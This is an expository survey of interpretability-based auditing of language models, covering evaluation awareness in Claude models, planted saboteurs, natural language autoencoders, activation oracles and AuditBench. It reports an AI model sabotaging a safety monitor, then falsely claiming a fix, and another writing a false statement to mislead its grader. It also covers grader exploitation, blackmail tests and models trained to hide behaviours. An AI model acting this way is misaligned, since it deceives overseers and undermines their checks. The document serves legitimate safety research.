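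Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal features at different stages of training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had become stronger. They were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed these features with steering vectors and reran the tests. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

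The experiment cast doubt on how much of Sonnet 4.5's good test behaviour would carry over to real use, but Anthropic still considered the model very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. The company reported that even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better.

The researchers also checked whether differences in these features from one response to the next predicted whether the model would mention being tested. They did so only slightly, and some of this could be trivial because the features may respond to the remark itself. When the researchers used only the prompt, the prediction was weaker still but remained above chance. The features also weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned, even among those that never mentioned a test.

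Suppressing the features may have increased misbehaviour even if the model had not been strategically deceptive. Anthropic pointed out that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. It is also hard to know whether the steered model behaved as the normal model would in a real situation, because there was no ground truth for Sonnet 4.5.

De la Fuente describes a test on a constructed model, in which Tim Hua and colleagues trained the model to behave differently during evaluations and found that steering could override the cue that it was being evaluated.

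A developer who only wants to detect evaluation awareness may not need an autoencoder. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes could separate evaluation prompts from real-world ones in ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. Developers can also study how awareness affects behaviour by making the tests more realistic, which requires no access to the model's internals. Anthropic concluded that it also needed more realistic tests, and recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of safety evaluations before release.

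### Three planted saboteurs

Some forms of misalignment might be obvious enough for a purely behavioural audit to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this with five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left two harmless. They did not train the saboteurs to evade an audit. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the monitor's lists of phrases for detecting deception and reported that the problem was fixed.

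The team ran a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, and Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

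On its own, the agent would have missed two of the saboteurs. It usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and wrote its report. If an ordinary conversation scored 2 for misbehaviour and one with sabotage scored 10, five cases of sabotage among 2,000 conversations would raise the average only from 2.00 to 2.02. The harmless models also misbehaved erratically, which made such differences harder to see. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

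According to Treutlein and colleagues, the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the released version of Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. The result is good evidence that Anthropic could catch an overt saboteur without white-box tools, provided a person reads the transcripts. It is little evidence that Anthropic could catch a model that sabotages subtly, hides its intentions or recognises the audit. The researchers named all three as subjects for further work.

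### Translating activations into sentences

White-box tools might help with thoughts a model doesn't put into words, but an auditor who uses an autoencoder still has to work out what each latent means. Anthropic's newest tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), produces ordinary text instead.

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a written explanation. The reconstructor, which keeps only the early layers of its copy, turns the explanation back into an activation. Training works like this:

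1. Run the original model on some text and save an activation h from one layer.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a token, and have the verbaliser write an explanation.
3. Give only the explanation to the reconstructor, which produces its own activation, ĥ.
4. Measure the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write explanations with a low error, and adjust the reconstructor so that ĥ moves closer to h.

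Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, then FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An explanation can raise this score without being true or even readable, and in some early experiments the score rose while the text turned into gibberish. The researchers avoided gibberish by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Each of these changes lowered the score only slightly, so most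 of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text, but they had no direct way to check claims about what the model believed. The verbaliser might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

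They also tested the NLAs on questions with known answers, such as a user's occupation when the text implied it. The explanations generally became more informative during training, though on one of the five tests accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests could show that NLAs were improving but not that they were necessary.

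### The planted motive without its documents

To test usefulness, the researchers returned to the Claude Haiku model that was trained to score well with reward models. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that excluded the Oxford documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

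Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the success rates for auditors that could not search the training data. With an NLA, they won 12% to 15% of the time. Without one, they won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The results also depended on which data the auditor could search:

| Training data available to the auditor | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
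|---|---|---|
| None | More wins | No reliable improvement |
| Data from the first stage, including the Oxford documents | No improvement | No reliable improvement |
| All the data | More wins | No reliable improvement |

Auditors who had only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Those who had all the data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the later stage and mostly searched there. Plain search therefore worked very well when auditors looked in the right place, and the NLA helped most when they had no data to search.

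In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and applied the NLA to the answer. Some of the explanations described the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder had a latent for chocolate in recipes but no clear one for the motive behind it. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors found, so they helped mainly by connecting the habits to a common cause.

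The verbaliser began as a copy of the Haiku model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford study. Its explanations may partly come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. This matters more to a scientist who wants to know what a particular activation represents than to an auditor, who could make the same kind of copy of any model their company has trained.

The test has other weaknesses. The NLA mentioned the motive only when the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located the relevant feature. With a later layer, it mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals because the old rules had undervalued it, but the change could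 have favoured their tool. Even the best auditors without training data failed at least 85% of the time.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, a user in distress mentioned vodka and Opus replied in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

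The researchers saw the same pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the language that the model later used and rarely mentioned any other. The model seemed to give too much weight to the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that the cause was finetuning data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such data.

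This is one of the best-corroborated uses of an NLA, because the faulty data exist independently of the tool. Searching the finetuning data for English prompts with answers in other languages might have found the same mistake with less effort, but the NLA's output suggested what to look for.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the calculator. References to deception appeared only as it gave its answer, so the researchers doubted it had planned to deceive anyone. They checked this account with an attribution graph, which also showed the early answer having more influence than the calculator's. Attribution graphs are a quite different white-box method, so the agreement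 is useful evidence.

The largest investigation concerned evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and used another language model to judge whether each explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its explanations was judged positive. The judge's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186 explanations.

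Counting transcripts this way can turn a small error rate into a large one. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, and the errors were independent, the chance of flagging a transcript by mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The researchers therefore needed transcripts from real use to estimate a noise floor. They found signs of awareness in two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool. In both, the user was designing an evaluation, so the NLA's output reflected the topic of the conversation rather than a belief that the conversation was a test. In ordinary conversations on Claude's website, the rate was below 1%.

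The measured rate was above 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never said that it suspected a test. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Both figures are well above the noise floor, but a rate just over 5% is less convincing, because the floor of 4% was measured on only 50 transcripts and its true value could be as high as about 14%.

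On the test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. The 50 randomly sampled tokens apparently did not include the short passages in which Opus mentioned a test, and even the tokens next to those passages showed no sign of awareness. The percentages are therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often Opus believes it is being evaluated.

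Nobody can observe what Opus believed, so the researchers checked whether the measurements changed when its beliefs should have changed. On six evaluations, the measured rate rose when they added a steering vector for evaluation awareness and fell when they subtracted it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be chance. The rewriting is the more independent check because it doesn't rely on another reading of the activations.

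An obvious black-box baseline would be to ask Opus afterwards whether the conversation was a test, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge might also work. They prefer NLAs because a follow-up question lets the model reconsider all the clues, and because a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons to expect an advantage, but not measurements of one. The researchers also accept that linear probes might work. Probes would certainly take less compute, since an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation and becomes impractical on transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

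### White-box findings in later system cards

Developers publish the results of such audits in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, shows that sparse autoencoders were still in use in 2026. It lists latents for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and guilt over wrongdoing. Researchers used gradients to estimate which latents had influenced the model's behaviour.

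During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task, though the model never wrote this in its visible reasoning. Anyone who read the program could have spotted the false statement, so the NLA was needed only for the motive, which is the hardest part to verify.

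Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to corroborate this kind of reasoning with a small experiment on Opus 4.6. They asked for an odd number but added a line to the instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA explanations and used the reconstructor to turn the difference into a steering vector. Steering with this vector made Opus give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. This supports the explanation, since the edit did not include any instruction to choose an odd number. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public API.

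In later system cards, Anthropic similarly reported that Mythos 5, like Opus 4.8, showed significant rates of awareness of being tested or graded, and did not always mention it. Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but Anthropic had seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives figures from the card for Fable 5. In coding exercises where the model might try to exploit the grader, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model was trying to exploit the grader. Almost all of this was visible only with interpretability tools. According to the blog, it affected how the model presented its work, for instance by adding more hedges, but not the code itself.

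Nearly all of these findings come from Anthropic's studies of its own models, and outsiders can't repeat them without the weights. Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models, which lets others test the method but not its conclusions about Claude. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has criticised the strength of the evidence from current alignment assessments and thinks the problems are often worse at other developers. Redwood accepts the present assessments mainly because models at Mythos's level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. It is unsure whether the same techniques would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

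## How the way a behaviour is planted changes the result, 2025 to 2026

In its 2025 auditing game, Anthropic used a single model and planted a motive in it partly through documents that some auditors could search. The results of such a test might depend as much on the planting method as on the tools. Several teams have since planted the same behaviours in different ways and run the same tools on each version. Success rates varied widely, and tools that did well on one version often failed on another.

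### Five ways to plant a behaviour

The most direct way to plant a behaviour is to train a model on conversations in which an assistant shows it. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude play PRISM-4, a fictional model with a given behaviour, and collected 3,000 of its conversations. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the trained model would act normally most of the time, then trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the assistant's side of all 6,000.

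A model can also learn a behaviour through training on documents that describe it. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers saw a model called PRISM-4 behave that way. After this training, Llama shows the behaviour when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. To plant a liking for Italian food, the preferred response might suggest risotto and the rejected one a curry. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), increases this margin:

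margin = log [p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a response, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before training. Training depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it does less to make the model copy features they share, such as style.

Researchers normally apply these three methods to a finished model. A fourth method mixes the behaviour into the model's normal post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Szablewski and colleagues did this with OLMo 2, whose developers have published all its training data. They altered part of the preference data and reran that stage of training. Of the five methods, this is probably the closest to how a developer might introduce a bad habit by accident.

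The fifth method is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the responses of a "teacher" that already has the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues always used students and teachers from different model families, because closely related models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, which would have confused the results.

### Turning activations into words

Many of the tools in these studies translate activations into words. The simplest, the logit lens, takes an activation h from a middle layer and applies the model's output step to it directly, as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged:

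scores = W · norm(h)

W is the matrix that normally turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and norm rescales the activation first. The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe h.

The remaining layers may change the activation a great deal. Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, and its later layers swap the two values. At the output, the first dimension corresponds to "bread" and the second to "submarine". If a middle-layer activation is (1, 0), the model will output "submarine", but the logit lens will give "bread".

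The Jacobian lens corrects for such changes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a tiny change to a middle-layer activation changes the final-layer activations at the same token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer:

scores = W · norm(J · h)

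In the example, J swaps the two dimensions, turning (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the lens gives "submarine". The average covers many prompts because Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, not just its effect in one context.

In safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model when Anthropic released it in 2025, the lens surfaced words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model did not write them, and sometimes "fake" or "fictional". Removing the representations behind "fake" and "fictional" could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The lens also surfaced "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code.

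However, the basic version can only identify concepts expressed by a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model's layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, puts the most informative layers of Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of its depth.

An activation oracle answers questions in ordinary language. It is a copy of the model under study, finetuned to accept activations as part of its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds:

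- questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone they asked for
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive
- predictions of the words just before or after the activations

The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. Near the start of the network, the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the activation h at each placeholder, after scaling v to the same length as h:

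h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v has length 2, they multiply v by 5 before adding it. A user can then ask the oracle about models it wasn't trained on, as long as those models derive from the same original.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles mainly on planted behaviours. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

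But oracles often guess wrong, and they are not trained to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simply prompting a model worked well for detecting hallucinations, so an oracle may not be worth the trouble for common tasks.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses a further problem, which it calls text inversion. An oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case reading the text would work just as well. Karvonen and colleagues had tried to rule this out by training models on facts about invented people and giving them only a person's name. Asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the figure was 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some information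 that the text did not contain, though not reliably.

### Traces on unrelated text

Planted behaviours may be easy to find because training on one narrow subject changes the model everywhere. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 planted models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from documents, some gave bad advice, some hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

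The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random passages of text and computed the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_finetuned − h_original)

The passages had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, but δ still revealed it. Minder and colleagues inserted δ into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and recorded which words the model predicted. At the most informative token, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and the behaviour. They also used δ as a steering vector. With it, a model trained on risky financial advice started promoting high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

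An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had learned. With these readouts and five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the readouts identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent still reached 82% without asking any questions.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, since a model trained only on documents about baking, for example, can improve its predictions during training by always representing baking, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the finetuned model's activations along δ with those of the original model. All three models they tested got worse at predicting their own finetuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

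Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. One ordinary text for every ten planted documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, no agent reliably identified the subject. The mixing also made the models absorb the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Finetuning for a broader subject area left weaker but still partly detectable traces. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on a frontier model, whose developer trains it on many kinds of data at once. Someone could also deliberately hide a backdoor from the method. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) found that comparisons of activations fail if the backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary text.

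### AuditBench's four groups of models

AuditBench, released in February 2026, let researchers compare tools across planting methods. Sheshadri and colleagues built four versions of a model for each of 14 behaviours, making 56 models in total. They planted each behaviour using either conversations or documents, then applied one of two kinds of training to discourage the model from confessing it.

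For this second stage, an automated attacker extracted confessions, and a language model rewrote them to remove anything revealing. Half the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half were trained with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation), which also steers a model away from the original confessions, and they confessed less often.

The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, so the agent needed no special tool to find them.

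The best tool, which was black-box, has the model continue raw text instead of answering a user, and it raised success to 58.0%. It worked only with scaffolding, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 different openings and collects all the continuations. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Scaffolded versions of two other black-box tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

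The 58.0% also depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to reveal their contents when it continues a text, and the tool succeeded on these models more than 80% of the time. It helped much less on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all if they had also been trained with KTO.

The effect of white-box tools also depended on the planting method. The table shows how much the agent's success rate changed when it had a white-box tool, averaged over five such tools.

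| Planting method | Training against confession | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Imitation | About zero |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

On the last group, 9 of the 12 added tools, including black-box ones, made the agent worse, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points. Results from the first group alone would have suggested that white-box tools help.

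White-box tools helped in some cases. The default agent found one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in only 1 of 16 runs on the model in the first group. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8 and activation oracles to 14, but two of the scaffolded black-box tools reached 15. No white-box tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent found it when a scaffolded tool had the model write the user's messages, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

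### Good evidence that did not help the agent

Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with cheaper tests. In one, a language model was told what the planted behaviour was and judged whether each of a tool's outputs was strong evidence of it. Several tools did well on these tests without making the agent more successful.

Evidence of a planted behaviour is much easier to recognise if you already know what the behaviour is. One planted model cheated at programming by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder surfaced a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which looks like a good clue to anyone who knows about the cheating. The agent didn't know about it and asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding. Black-box evidence could be just as hard to interpret. Another model was planted with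 growing enthusiasm, and summaries of its conversations plainly described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

Some tools also misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have. The agent investigated these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%, from 35.5% without the tool. In other runs, the agent received summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that holds long test conversations. When it read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from the summaries.

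The agent also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

A better agent or a better-designed tool might therefore change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the agent found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the document-trained models with a redesigned honesty-steering tool, up from 35% to 39% with the original. This is about as good as scaffolded text completion, which had reached 83% to 87% on these models without using activations.

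*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report the behaviours they have learned. An agent did better on AuditBench with this method than with any earlier white-box or black-box tool.

A tool can also fail because the planted behaviour is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with Qwen3-14B, the basis of the benchmark's smaller versions. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of the larger Llama models showed their behaviours more than ordinary Llama did, but some showed them much more strongly than others. A tool might therefore do better on one group of models only because those models misbehave more often.

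### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski and colleagues designed their July 2026 study to rule out this explanation. They planted three harmless behaviours in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, models of about one billion parameters each: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military.

They used seven training recipes. One used the altered post-training data, and the other six used conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. For each behaviour, they adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until all the versions showed it about equally often. For example, most OLMo versions repeated the false baking facts in 23% to 31% of relevant responses and mentioned submarines in about 75% to 80%. The behaviours almost never appeared on unrelated prompts. This produced 61 models,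 which they used, along with some specially prompted models, as teachers for another 96.

They tested activation oracles with 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. The oracles described how the trained model's activations differed from the original's, and a language model that had not been told the behaviour used these descriptions to guess what training had changed.

| Models | Oracle accuracy |
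|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Trained with altered post-training data | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Distillation cut the oracles' accuracy by more than half, although the students showed the behaviours about as often as their teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data may have an unnatural style, which leaves a signature in the activations. A student trains only on the teacher's ordinary-looking answers, so it can learn the behaviour without the signature.

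The more realistic post-training method produced models that were among the hardest to interpret with oracles and steering. Otherwise, no recipe was consistently easy or hard, and the order of difficulty changed between behaviours, between tools, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The submarine habit was also harder to detect with the tools when the researchers planted it using newly generated data instead of adapting existing data.

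Random variation in training probably does not explain these differences. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders and got similar results both times. However, they had the resources to do this for only one behaviour, which the tools were generally bad at finding.

### Why the two studies disagree about mixing

Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible to make planted models more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues mixed planted and unrelated data in equal amounts and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. Among the students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on average when the teacher had learned from conversations, but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had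 learned from documents.

Part of the disagreement may come from how well the models learned the behaviour. In the earlier study, mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, and a weaker behaviour should leave a weaker trace. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this by training the mixed models until they showed the behaviour as often as the unmixed ones. But weaker learning can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three models in the earlier experiment lost most of the trace while keeping much more of the false information. The studies also used different tools and mostly different behaviours, which could also have affected the results.

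Adding ordinary training data therefore does not guarantee a harder or more realistic test. Karvonen and colleagues had tested their oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping model that other researchers had built. They noted that general chat made up 90% of the training data for two of the three, and hoped this would prevent traces that were too easy to read, but it may not have done so.

### From small planted models to the frontier

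In the Lottery study, the tools usually worked best when they could compare the altered model with its original. An auditor of a frontier model may have no suitable original. A developer could use an earlier version, but ordinary training changes many things between versions. Minder and colleagues also found that chat training leaves little that their method can detect.

Sparse autoencoders did worst. Szablewski and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder for Gemma to look for latents on unrelated prompts whose labels related to the planted behaviour. To estimate how many would turn up by chance, they also searched each model for latents related to a behaviour it did not have. Only one of the twelve models had more relevant latents than this chance level, and only slightly more. The result covers a single autoencoder at one layer of a small model, so it doesn't show that all autoencoders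 would fail.

The whole study has similar limits. A model with one billion parameters may be too small for sophisticated deception, and a planted fondness for submarines is a poor proxy for it. The researchers altered only one stage of post-training, and a behaviour that arose earlier might be even harder to find. Larger models might also represent their behaviours more clearly, which would make the tools more effective. The study is therefore much better evidence that the planting method affects a tool's score than evidence of how any tool would score on a frontier model.

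AuditBench's main models have 70 billion parameters, which partly makes up for the difference in size, and some of their behaviours would be worrying in practice. AuditBench also found that the planting method changed which tools helped, but it did not ensure that the versions it compared misbehaved equally often.

### Repairing the planted models

One response is to keep testing tools on planted models but build better ones. Szablewski and colleagues want benchmarks to include several planting methods and base models, report how often each model shows its behaviour, and use distillation as an easy way to produce hard cases. A tool that worked on all of these would have much stronger support than one tested only on models built in one way.

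*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes also checking whether planting a behaviour has damaged the model. The model should show the planted behaviour and keep its general abilities, and its writing and activations should look normal on unrelated prompts. Many existing models fail this test. In one set, which had learned to give only yes-or-no answers, chat quality fell to 86% of the original model's. The written reasoning scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable from the original model.

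Damage to a model seems to affect how well interpretability tools work on it. Wang and colleagues compared two of the Lottery's cake models that both showed the behaviour 71% of the time. One gave normal answers in ordinary chat, while the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens found relevant words more often in the first. Across 19 of the Lottery models, the lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. This doesn't prove that damage caused the lens to fail, since the training recipe could have affected both, but it suggests that narrow training can make a planted model harder to read as well as easier.

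To limit damage, Wang and colleagues recommend preference training over imitation, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to the original model:

W_new = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_planted

If a weight was 1.0 before training and 1.4 afterwards, q = 0.5 keeps half the change and gives 1.2. Lower values of q preserve more of the original model but weaken the planted behaviour. The researchers also advise against routinely mixing in chat data, so they disagree with Minder and colleagues about one of the simplest repairs.

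They then planted medical biases, which are more realistic faults. One model leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. An AI auditor's success again varied with how well the model had kept its abilities and natural behaviour.

These improvements would make a test fairer, but they can't establish how hard it should be. Distillation produces harder models, and repairing damage may produce easier ones, at least for the logit lens. To choose between them, researchers would need to know which is more like a frontier model with a fault that wasn't planted. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their planting methods comes closest, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted model. Faults that developers find and confirm in real models would help answer the question. For example, Anthropic traced Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to reply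 in the wrong language to faulty training data. Such cases are rare, however, and may not include the faults that are hardest to find.

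## Whether better synthetic data would have predicted the failures, 2026

In the toy data of 2022, sparse autoencoders recovered the true features almost completely. On real language models, they later did worse than simple baselines at detecting known concepts and at steering. Studies from 2026 mostly support the explanation that the 2022 data was too easy and that harder synthetic data would have predicted the failures, at least for detection. They give less support to the other possibility, that researchers can't learn much about language models from synthetic data, however carefully they make it.

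### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench in February 2026, with features meant to behave more like real concepts. As in the toy data, an activation is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its strength. What changed is how the program sets the strengths:

1. For every feature i, draw a random number gᵢ from a normal distribution. The draws are slightly correlated, so some features tend to get high numbers together.
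2. Switch the feature on if gᵢ is above a threshold τᵢ, which is higher for rarer features.
3. Give each active feature the strength cᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ), where μᵢ is its average strength, σᵢ is the spread and εᵢ is a new random number.
4. If a feature has a parent that is off, set its strength to zero. If the parent is on, multiply the strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's average. Allow only one child of each parent at a time.

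Suppose "dog" has an average strength of 5, and in one sample its strength is 6 while that of "golden retriever" is initially 4. The program scales "golden retriever" up to 4 × 6/5 = 4.8, so together the two features add 6d_dog + 4.8d_retriever to the activation. If "dog" had been off, "golden retriever" would have added nothing. "Poodle" can't be on in the same sample.

The most common features are active in about 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%, which correspond to thresholds of about 0.25 and 3.3. About two thirds of the 16,384 features belong to family trees. Each of the 128 trees has one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real language models also have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

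### How a "dog" latent can miss golden retrievers

Hierarchy can cause feature absorption, in which the latent for a general concept stops responding to some special cases. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions d and r, each with strength 1 when active. A text about another breed then gives the activation d, and a text about a golden retriever gives d + r.

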